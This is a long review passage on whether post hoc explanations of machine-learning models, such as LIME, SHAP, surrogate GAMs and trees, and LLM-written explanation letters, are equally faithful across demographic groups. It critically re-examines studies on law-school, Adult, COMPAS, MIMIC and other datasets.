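
Suppose the bank's model gives a borrower with three missed payments and $40,000 of debt a 62 percent risk of default. LIME might produce this formula:

risk = 0.30 + 0.04 × missed payments + 0.003 × debt in thousands

The formula gives 54 percent for this borrower, with missed payments and debt each adding 12 points. It is meant only for borrowers like this one. It doesn't have to reproduce the model's prediction, and here it differs by 8 points. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calls this difference the anchoring gap. Across 160 tasks, the larger the gap was, the greater LIME's advantage in fidelity over an explanation forced to match the prediction.

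*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also explains one prediction at a time, but divides the prediction among the features. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the person's feature values one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in the prediction. That change depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages it over every order.

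Suppose the bank's average prediction is 30 percent. Knowing only the borrower's missed payments raises it to 40 percent, knowing only the debt raises it to 46, and knowing both raises it to 62. Missed payments add 10 points if they come first and 16 if they come second, so their SHAP value is the average, 13 points. Debt adds 16 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, so its value is 19. The average prediction and the two SHAP values add up to the final prediction, 30 + 13 + 19 = 62.

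With M features, the general formula for a feature's value is

value of feature i = sum over sets S of |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! × (prediction knowing S and i − prediction knowing S)

S ranges over every set of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. MIMIC's 49 features form too many sets to try them all, so software estimates the values from a sample.

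The other two methods are global, meaning that each uses one simple model to approximate the black-box model for everyone. Researchers train this surrogate on the black-box model's predictions instead of the real labels. A generalized additive model (GAM) fits a separate curve for each feature and adds their heights to get a prediction. A user can look at each curve, but the GAM can't represent, for example, that debt matters only for young borrowers.

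A small decision tree classifies a case through a short series of yes-or-no tests. *ReasonX* (2026) uses a tree at most three tests deep to explain a boosted-tree model that predicts whether income exceeds $50,000. The tree's predictions match the model's on 92.1 percent of held-out cases. A deeper tree would match more often but be harder to read.

### Fidelity and two ways to compare it

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the black-box model's predictions. Balagopalan and colleagues measure it in three ways. Accuracy is the share of people for whom the explanation and the model give the same yes-or-no prediction. AUROC measures how well the explanation ranks the people the model flags above those it doesn't. Mean error is the average of the explanation's prediction minus the model's.

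An explanation can have high fidelity to a model that is wrong. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network on California housing data. On ordinary test data, the surrogate had a fidelity of roughly 0.65 and was less accurate than the network. In the high-income part of the data, its fidelity was about the same, but it was more accurate than the network. In the low-income part, fidelity fell to 0.29.

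Balagopalan and colleagues define two fidelity gaps:

gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

gap between groups = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups, ignoring signs

If the bank's explanation agrees with the model on 90 of the 100 borrowers in group A and 76 of the 100 in group B, overall fidelity is 83 percent. The gap from average is 7 points, and the gap between groups is 14. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), a later study of what causes such gaps, uses both measures.

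When there are only two groups and fidelity means accuracy, each gap determines the other:

gap from average = better-served group's share of people × gap between groups

### Judging a model by its explanation

An auditor may have a company's explanations of its model but not the model itself. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) ask whether the explanations would reveal the model's unfairness. They call an explanation fairness-preserving if it scores about the same as the model on a fairness measure.

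In one example, a model gives a positive prediction to members of one group above a score of 5 and to members of the other above 6. If the groups are equally large, an explanation with a single cut-off will place it near 5.5, which is wrong for both. When the group with the stricter rule made up 27 percent of people, LIME's cut-off was much closer to 5, so a user would see one rule that is roughly right for the majority and would not see that the model uses a different rule for the minority.

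Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general result for demographic parity. For each person x, let B(x) be the black-box model's prediction, E(x) the explanation's, and e(x) = E(x) − B(x) the error. Averaging over a group gives

mean of E = mean of B + mean of e

This holds in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

parity gap of E − parity gap of B = mean of e in group 1 − mean of e in group 0

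An explanation shows the model's parity gap correctly only if its mean error is the same in both groups. The proof uses only subtraction, so the result holds for both good and bad explanations. When the team checked it on decision trees, the two sides of the equation were equal, as the proof guarantees.

The theorem uses signed errors, so it is quite different from a comparison of accuracy. The bank's model flags 42 borrowers in group A and 20 in group B. The table shows two possible explanations of the model.

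| Explanation's mistakes | Fidelity in A, B | Flagged in A, B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10 flags in A, adds 10 in B | 90%, 90% | 32, 30 | 2 points |
| Misses 10 flags in A and adds 10 others there | 80%, 100% | 42, 20 | 22 points |

The explanation that is equally accurate for both groups hides nearly all of the model's 22-point gap, while the one that is much less accurate for group A shows the gap exactly. To find out whether an explanation hides a disparity, an auditor should check the gap in mean error rather than the gap in accuracy.

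Even a small gap in mean error matters when the model's own disparity is small. On MIMIC, the logistic regression has a parity gap of 1.4 points between the sexes, and the mean error of the tree that explains it differs between them by 1.9 points. The paper gives the sizes of these gaps but not their directions, so the tree's parity gap could be about 3.3 points in the same direction as the model's or 0.5 points in the opposite direction. Someone who read only the tree would think either that the model was more than twice as unequal as it is or that it favoured the other sex.

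The theorem doesn't give an outside auditor a way to correct for this. Calculating the mean error in each group requires the model's predictions, and anyone who has those can measure the model's parity gap directly. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, that post hoc methods can't certify that a model reasons the same way about each group. A company can also deliberately choose a flattering explanation, a practice known as fairwashing.

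### The test on four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues trained the black-box models, which are logistic regressions and small neural networks, on half of each dataset. They trained the explanations on another 30 percent of the rows, used 10 percent to choose the explanations' settings, and kept 10 percent for the final test. They fit LIME and SHAP to the models' probabilities, and the GAM and the tree to the models' yes-or-no predictions. They repeated everything five times. MLforHealth hosts the code, along with every dataset except MIMIC.

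The table shows gaps in accuracy for explanations of the neural network, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Groups | LIME, from average | LIME, between groups | GAM, from average | Tree, from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Five races | 21.4 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Adult | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS | Two races | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| MIMIC | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

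When LIME explained the logistic regression instead, no gap from average was above 2 points, which makes sense because a weighted sum can approximate a logistic regression more easily than it can a neural network. But explaining a simple model doesn't guarantee small gaps. The tree that explained the MIMIC logistic regression had an AUROC gap of 8.1 points between the sexes, over twice the 3.6-point gap in the model's own AUROC.

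The paper's summary reports gaps between groups of up to 7 percent. In an MIT news office article, *In bias we trust?*, Zewe (2022) interprets this to mean that explanations are wrong 7 percent more often for some races in the law-school data. That is close to the gaps for the GAM (7.3 points) and the tree (7.4 points), but LIME's gap is 12.2 points on the same data and 20.6 points on Adult.

### How far the datasets can be compared

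The accuracy of LIME's explanations was three times as unequal across groups on the law-school data as on Adult, measured by the gap from average. Adult was worse when measured by the gap between groups. The two measures rank the datasets differently because the datasets differ in the number and size of their groups.

On Adult, LIME's agreement with the network was 6.9 points lower for the worse-served group than on average, and 20.6 points lower than for the other group. Dividing 6.9 by 20.6 gives 0.33, which must be the better-served group's share of people. Women make up about a third of Adult, so men had the worse explanations. LIME can have agreed with the network on at most 79 percent of men, because its agreement for women cannot exceed 100 percent. The gap from average looks modest because men make up two thirds of the dataset and so lower the average. If women had been worse off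 by the same 20.6 points, the gap from average would have been nearly 14.

The paper's appendix lists the worst-served group for the GAM and the tree, but not for LIME. On Adult, it lists men in three of four cases. The exception is the tree that explains the neural network, for which it lists women. But that tree's accuracy gaps, 1.1 and 3.4 points, also imply that men were worse off, so the appendix may have ranked the groups by AUROC instead.

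The same arithmetic suggests that LIME's explanations were less accurate for Black defendants on COMPAS, where they are the larger group, and for women on MIMIC. Zewe reports that explanations are often much less accurate for minoritized groups. In the appendix, however, explanations are least accurate for the largest group in 7 of the 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate. On the three datasets with two groups, they are less accurate for the smaller group in half of the combinations.

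The law-school figure is also less certain because there are five groups, some of them small. The gap from average is measured for the worst of the five, and the more small groups there are, the more likely it is that one does badly by chance. The test set has about 2,040 students. If its racial make-up is like that of Wightman's full study, it includes about 120 Black and 85 Asian American students, and other groups may be smaller still.

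The large law-school gaps also depend on the team's decision to train the black-box models on equal numbers of passes and failures, which it did only for this dataset. Without this balancing, LIME's gap between groups for the neural network was 2.9 points instead of 12.2, though for logistic regression it rose from 1.5 to 4.6. Models trained on the original proportions predict almost no failures, so an explanation can match them by predicting that everyone will pass.

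Accuracy is a problem on Adult too. The neural network predicts a high income for about 25 percent of men and 9 percent of women. An explanation that predicted a low income for everybody would agree with it on 75 percent of men and 91 percent of women, a gap of 16 points. LIME's gap is larger, so it did worse by this measure than an explanation that gives everyone the same prediction. Yet its AUROC gap is only 3 points and its gap in mean error is 0.8 points. LIME ranked people almost equally well in both groups, and its average predictions differ between men and women by nearly the same amount as the network's. Most of the accuracy gap seems to come from people for whom LIME's prediction and the network's fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 cut-off.

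The error margins in the paper probably understate the uncertainty. The logistic regression's accuracy on COMPAS has a standard deviation of 0.0 points over the five runs. On a test set of 615 defendants, a new random split would typically change the accuracy by almost two points, so the runs apparently all used the same split. The paper also calls many of the gaps statistically significant, based on a test of whether they are above zero, but neither definition allows a negative gap. If the team applied the test to the gaps themselves, any five positive values would give a p-value of 0.03 and count as significant.

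It is safest to conclude that LIME's accuracy gap between groups was large on Adult and small on COMPAS and MIMIC. The gap was also large on the law-school dataset, but that result is not robust.

### Why SHAP had no gap

SHAP's fidelity gaps were zero on every dataset because Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of LIME and SHAP only at the person being explained. For that person, SHAP's values always add up to the model's prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Their sampling method enforces this as a constraint, so even rough estimates add up correctly.

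Two sets of SHAP values can add up to the same 62 percent but attribute it to completely different features, so the result is not evidence that SHAP explains everybody equally well. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which measured fidelity in other ways, found significant disparities most often with SHAP.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the explanation uses only some of the features, as a readable one usually must. In the bank example, leaving out the 13 points for missed payments lowers the total from 62 to 49 percent, so the explanation no longer matches the model's decision on whether to flag the borrower. In explanations of the MIMIC neural network, both SHAP and LIME had larger AUROC gaps when the team used fewer features, and the trends on Adult were similar. The GAM and the tree showed no steady pattern. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that their main results probably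 understate the gaps people would meet in practice.

### Attempts to narrow the gaps

The team first tried giving more weight to the cases LIME gets wrong, using a method called Just Train Twice. The method fits LIME's formula once, multiplies the weights of the imaginary people for whom the formula and the black-box model disagree, and fits the formula again. It doesn't need group labels, which the imaginary people don't have. The AUROC gap for the neural network shrank on three datasets but not on COMPAS, where it was already below one point. Gaps of one or two points remained, including on Adult.

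For the tree, the team copied rows from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This didn't help on most datasets. On MIMIC, it looked promising for the neural network but substantially widened the gap for logistic regression.

Balancing the groups while training the black-box model also had mixed effects. For the law-school neural network, LIME's gap from average fell from 21.4 to 12.6 points, but the tree's gap rose from 11.5 to 17.4. On Adult, LIME's gap barely changed.

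Dai and colleagues had proposed a more direct approach, which adds a penalty to LIME's fitting step when the explanation's parity gap differs from the model's. They tried it on a neural network trained on COMPAS and called the results promising, but they presented the method mainly to start a discussion.

Explanations may also be less accurate for some groups because the models are unfair. Balagopalan and colleagues used adversarial debiasing to train fairer neural networks on the law-school data and MIMIC. On the law-school data, the parity gap fell from 14 to 9 points, and the tree's accuracy gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the debiased network learned from the original proportions of passes and failures, while the other network learned from balanced ones. When an ordinary network learned from the original proportions,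 the tree's accuracy gap was 3.9 points.

The debiased law-school network was also a poor model, with an AUROC of 0.62. When the team reduced its parity gap to about one point, it predicted a pass for over 99 percent of students, so it was fair only in the trivial sense of giving almost everyone the same prediction. On MIMIC, debiasing reduced the tree's accuracy gap only from 2.0 to 1.6 points and increased its AUROC gap from 3.0 to 4.1.

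The team also removed information about the groups from the data. On MIMIC, it kept ten features that had no measured statistical relationship with sex. A model could then barely predict a patient's sex (AUROC 0.54). Accuracy gaps for the GAM and the tree fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the tree still had AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points. The black-box models flagged only about 3 percent of patients, so an explanation that flagged nobody would have agreed with them about 97 percent of the time. The rarity of flags may therefore explain the small accuracy gaps better than the removal of information about sex does.

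On the law-school data, the same procedure left so little useful information that every model predicted the same outcome for all students. Balancing the labels fixed this, and the accuracy gaps were then below one point, but the neural network's AUROC was again only 0.62.

Making explanations more accurate overall could also narrow the gaps between groups. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a 2026 study of explanations written by language models, found 19 differences between social groups in how faithfully the text described a prediction. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two models with the most faithful explanations, which made too few errors for differences to appear.

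### The simulated admissions officer

Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the harm from unequal explanations by simulating an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar and an explanation of that prediction. The table shows how likely they assumed the officer was to make the right decision.

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
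| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged whether beer reviews were positive, with help from a model and LIME. The researchers chose the figures for poor explanations themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation may make people doubt a correct prediction but may also help them notice a wrong one.

The simulation kept average fidelity at 85 percent while varying the fidelity for men and women by up to 15 percentage points from that average. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. The paper estimates that unequal explanations would lead to wrong decisions for more than 200 of the over 60,000 people who apply to law school in the United States each year.

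A short calculation gives about the same number. Suppose the model is right for 95 percent of applicants, as a model that passes nearly everybody would be. The officer then decides correctly 91.4 percent of the time with good explanations and 88.9 percent with poor ones. In the most extreme case, one sex always gets good explanations and the other gets them only 70 percent of the time, which makes decisions about the second group 0.8 percentage points less accurate. If half of the 60,000 applicants are in that group, this affects about 230 of them.

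So even a 30-point fidelity gap changes fewer than one decision in a hundred, though that gap is larger than any between two sexes or two races in the study's main results for the other datasets. The direction of the effect also depends on the assumed figures, since poor explanations would improve the officer's decisions if the model were right less than about 52 percent of the time. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation rests on strong assumptions and call for studies with real users.

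## Why explanation quality differs between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues used LIME to explain a neural network and found that the accuracy of the explanations differed between the sexes by 1.4 points on MIMIC and 20.6 points on Adult. The two datasets differ in so many ways that this comparison can't show what causes the gaps. Other researchers have looked for the cause by changing one property at a time or by studying other kinds of explanation.

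### Possible causes

A bank's explanations of its model's predictions may be less accurate for borrowers in group B for several reasons. The bank may have trained the model on too few borrowers from this group, or only on those with small debts, even though people with large debts also apply (covariate shift). Debt may predict default in one group but not in the other (concept shift), or the bank may not record something important, such as savings (an omitted variable). The model may also be too complex for a short explanation to describe accurately.

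The first four are common reasons for a model to be inaccurate for a group. It is less obvious why they would make explanations inaccurate, because fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model, regardless of the true outcome. For example, a model that wrongly rejects everyone in group B is very easy to explain. A problem in the data lowers fidelity mainly if it gives the model a shape that the explanation can't reproduce, such as a sharp bend where LIME fits a straight line.

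### A simulation with known causes

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested these causes on LIME. They generated 20,000 simulated people in two equal groups, each with two features and a yes-or-no outcome. A weighted sum of the features set the chance of a positive outcome at either 10 or 90 percent. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on 70 percent of the people, with and without group as an input, and used the rest to measure the gap in LIME's accuracy between the groups.

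| Cause | What the team varied | Largest gap for the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rows | One group's share of the training data, from 5 to 50% | 1.6 points |
| Covariate shift | How much of one feature's range the training data covered for one group, from 20 to 100% | 4.5 points |
| Concept shift | The effect of one feature on the outcome in one group | 27.6 points |
| Omitted variable | The effect of a feature that the model could not use | 1.6 points |

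Having few rows from the smaller group had little effect on the gap between groups. When the network did not use group as a feature, the gap was 0.19 points whether the smaller group supplied 5 or 50 percent of the training data. Covariate shift had a larger effect, but mostly on models that used group as a feature. With a fifth of the range covered, the network's gap was 4.5 points with group as a feature and 0.8 points without it.

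For concept shift, the team kept the feature's weight at 0.5 in one group and set it to 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5 in the other. They call these settings low, moderate and high shift, although the groups don't differ in the low setting. Between the moderate and high settings, the gap rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points for a network without group as a feature, and from 1.5 to 5.9 points for one with it. For logistic regression, the gap stayed below 0.6 points.

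The very large gap probably arises because the two features together nearly reveal a person's group in this experiment. The network can learn opposite rules for the two groups even without the group column, and LIME's single weighted sum can't reproduce both. Logistic regression can't learn opposite rules from these features. This makes it easy to explain, but it also made its predictive accuracy more unequal between the groups as the shift grew.

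The smaller effects in the table may be due to chance. The experiments on row counts and covariate shift appear to use the same set-up when the training data are complete and evenly split, but the network with group as a feature had a gap of 1.1 points in one and 0.18 points in the other.

### The same causes on Adult

Mhasawade and colleagues then looked for these effects on Adult. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately (the network's accuracy was about 78 percent for men and 91 percent for women). With equal numbers of men and women in the training data, LIME's accuracy gap was 7.8 points for a network that used sex and 6.7 points for one that didn't. For logistic regression, the gaps were 6.3 and 4.6 points.

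The team presents this as a test of concept shift, because the relation between working hours and income differs between the sexes. But the team had no version of Adult without that difference for comparison, so the result can't show that concept shift caused the gap.

Some effects were the opposite of those in the simulation. Leaving out nationality reduced the network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, whereas leaving out a relevant feature had widened the gap in the simulation. Including sex widened the gap on Adult, but including the group variable had narrowed it under simulated concept shift. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the Adult findings on concept shift and omitted variables as consistent.

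The experiment created covariate shift by removing men with long working hours from the training data. It had two versions, which differed only in whether the network used sex as an input. Putting the men back widened the network's gap from 0.5 to 2.9 points in one version and narrowed it from 4.6 to 2.9 in the other.

The Adult figures also vary too much between experiments to support fine distinctions. Two experiments seem to train logistic regression on equal numbers of men and women, but the model's gaps are 1.1 and 1.4 points in one and 4.6 and 6.3 points in the other.

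Two findings are more secure. Wherever the paper gives both figures for Adult, the network's gap is larger than the regression's. The ratio between the paper's two fidelity gaps also implies that LIME was less accurate for men, as it was in Balagopalan and colleagues' study. Men make up two thirds of Adult, so a shortage of data on men can't explain the lower accuracy. Mhasawade and colleagues call for new datasets with a known causal structure, which would allow a proper test on more realistic data than their simulation.

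### Other measures of explanation quality

An explanation can match a model's prediction and still be poor in other ways. *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, compares six explanation methods between racial groups on COMPAS, and between sexes on German Credit and a dataset of Portuguese school students. The methods include LIME, SHAP and three based on gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in each feature. The team used the methods to explain a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, over five random splits.

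| Measure | What the team checked | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, by prediction | How far the prediction moves when noise changes every feature outside the explanation's top five | 11 of 36 |
| Fidelity, by weights | How many of the top five match the largest weights in the logistic regression | 2 of 18 |
| Stability | How much the explanation changes when the person's features change slightly | 5 of 36 |
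| Consistency | How much the explanation changes when the method runs again on the same person | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | How many features have more than a minimal importance | 11 of 36 |

There were 30 significant gaps in 162 tests, when about eight would be expected by chance. German Credit and COMPAS each had 12, and the student data had 6. On COMPAS, five of the gaps were in fidelity, four in stability and three in sparsity. A gap in sparsity isn't necessarily unfair, because a model may really use more features for one group.

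Dai and colleagues' results for SHAP conflict with those of Balagopalan and colleagues, who found no fidelity gap because SHAP's values always add up to the prediction. Dai and colleagues tested whether SHAP identified the right features, and found significant fidelity gaps for both models on COMPAS. LIME had no significant gaps on COMPAS, which fits the small gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues found for it.

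The paper concludes that disparities are more likely when the model is complex. That holds for fidelity measured by prediction, where 7 of the 11 significant gaps involved the neural network. But across the four measures that apply to both models, the network had 15 significant gaps and the logistic regression had 13. The smallest p-value in the paper is 0.007, so no gap would remain significant after a strict correction for 162 tests.

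### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about language models that classify text. They applied six explanation methods, again including LIME and SHAP, to five models: TinyBERT, BERT, FairBERTa, GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large. The largest has about 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

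In the COMPAS dataset, each defendant was rewritten as a line of text listing their number of prior offences, age bracket, race, sex, type of charge and a "score factor" of 0 or 1. This factor appears to record whether the COMPAS score was medium or high, so the new models probably use the commercial tool's rating as a feature. The dataset includes 4,997 men and 1,175 women, which matches the total of 6,172 in ProPublica's group.

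The team used two kinds of fidelity measure. One deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the predicted probability falls, and the other keeps only those words. With these measures, 63 percent of runs on COMPAS had a significant gap in fidelity between men and women. Deleting words can leave unnatural text, so the team also tried masking each word in proportion to its importance. With masking, the share of runs with a significant gap fell below 40 percent.

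On COMPAS, explanations for men and women also differed significantly in how much they concentrated on a few words in 65 percent of runs, though the team considered the effect size worth attention in only 38 percent. TinyBERT had a significant gap in the explanations' sensitivity to small input changes in 26 of 30 COMPAS runs, while RoBERTa-large, the largest model, had none. More complex models therefore don't always produce more unequal explanations.

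The COMPAS results can't isolate the effect of gender, because the men and women also differ in age, previous offences and charges. To isolate it, Dhaini and colleagues used pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". When they trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on these pairs, more than 80 percent of runs still had significant gaps in explanation quality between genders. They conclude that explanation methods contribute to the disparities.

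The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The models' task was to identify the gender in each sentence, which required them to treat the two versions differently. A model could do this by checking for female words and labelling everything else male, and its explanations would then differ because this rule is asymmetric. The team's results also suggest that the models are a source of the difference, since different explanation methods often favoured the same gender when applied to the same model.

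### When a language model writes the explanation

A list of SHAP values means little to most loan applicants, so some researchers use language models to turn it into a letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether this step adds disparities. They trained a random forest on each of four datasets, leaving out the sensitive attributes, and picked 100 people per dataset who had received an unfavourable prediction. They then had each of five language models write every person a letter of at most 250 words explaining the three features with the largest SHAP values.

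Each prompt also contained the person's other features and the averages for accepted people. The team wrote three versions of each prompt, one that disclosed the sensitive attributes, one that withheld them and one that changed one of them. Another language model extracted the claims from each letter so that the team could compare them with the SHAP values. In a manual check of 100 letters, it had extracted the claims from 94 without error.

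| Dataset | Differences in faithfulness | Differences in tone | Example of a difference in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi employee survey | 13 | 0 | Mentions of support at work |
| German Credit | 4 | 2 | More background facts for older applicants |
| Portuguese students | 2 | 4 | Health mentioned mostly when it is poor |
| Law school | 0 | 0 | Disclaimers mostly for non-white applicants |

The team found 34 differences in content across the four datasets, and half of them involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most faithful models. In the law-school data, the "rejected applicants" are students whom the forest predicted would fail the bar. For 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white ones (19 and 6 people, out of 50 in each group), Claude's explanation included a statement that race and gender had played no role in the decision. When the team relabelled the non-white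 applicants as white and changed nothing else, their share fell to 10 percent.

These disclaimers use up some of the 250 words. When the prompt disclosed race and gender, letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0 percent when it withheld them. The law-school data have only three such features, so the drop is about two mentions in every five letters.

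The differences in faithfulness had another cause. In the Saudi survey, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. This level of experience was found in 53 percent of women and 26 percent of men. As a result, GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37 percent of letters to women and 70 percent of letters to men.

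Age showed the same pattern, and relabelling young employees as older hardly changed the error rate. The model made the same mistake about everyone with that feature value, and the value was more common in some groups. Such mistakes seem less common with the law-school features. Ministral 14B, one of the weakest models, got the direction right for 93 percent of those features, compared with 68 to 72 percent on the other datasets.

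Tone depended more on the label. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls on the student data, and relabelling girls as boys made their letters only as positive as the boys' letters. Withholding the attributes removed most such differences, but it also made GPT-4o-mini state more false feature values to women in the Saudi survey.

Only the two most expensive models, with the attributes withheld, showed no significant difference between groups. With about 50 people per group and a single prompt template, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. It also assumes the SHAP values are correct, so a letter perfectly faithful to them could still pass on their disparities.

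### Whether data alone can reveal unfair explanations

Popoola and Sheppard argue in their May 2026 survey that observed data can't show whether explanations are fair unless the auditor also makes causal assumptions. They define explanations as fair if

P(explanation | relevant features, group A) = P(explanation | relevant features, group B)

The relevant features exclude the sensitive attribute and its proxies. According to Popoola and Sheppard, checking this condition requires comparing the same person in both groups, but the data contain each person in only one. The auditor must therefore construct the missing counterpart, match the person with a similar person, or know the causal structure of the data. They don't prove this claim, and their formal proposition is instead that an auditor who can only query a model can't tell whether the company has substituted a fairer one for the audit.

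The argument is too strong for the definition as written, which compares two sets of people with the same relevant features. If the law-school data had enough Black and white students with equal grades and test scores, an auditor could compare their explanations directly. An auditor also doesn't need causal assumptions to test whether an explanation changes with the group label. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this by changing the label and regenerating the letter.

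An auditor has to make causal assumptions to decide which features are relevant. Kusner and colleagues believe that race affects LSAT scores. If so, an auditor might ask what explanation a student would have received had they been of another race and therefore had a different score. Answering that requires a causal model as well as the student data, so Fawkes and colleagues' objections to the causal model of the law-school data apply here too.

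Popoola and Sheppard's survey is unreliable in places in its account of earlier work. They cite Mhasawade and colleagues for the finding that SHAP and LIME can each miss disparities that appear when the two are combined, but that study tested only LIME and left SHAP to future work. Popoola and Sheppard's own experiment on recidivism data is better evidence, since SHAP alone showed no group difference in stability (p = 0.96) but the average of SHAP and LIME did (p = 0.002). They also credit Anders and colleagues with an impossibility proof in one place and with only specific attacks in another.

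The survey describes a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues as finding less faithful and less stable explanations for minority patients, but *Fairness via Explanation Quality* describes the same paper as extending SHAP to explain unfairness. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* also claims to be the first study of gaps between groups across several measures of explanation quality. Much of the survey's account of why minority groups get worse explanations depends on the Begley paper, though the causal argument does not.
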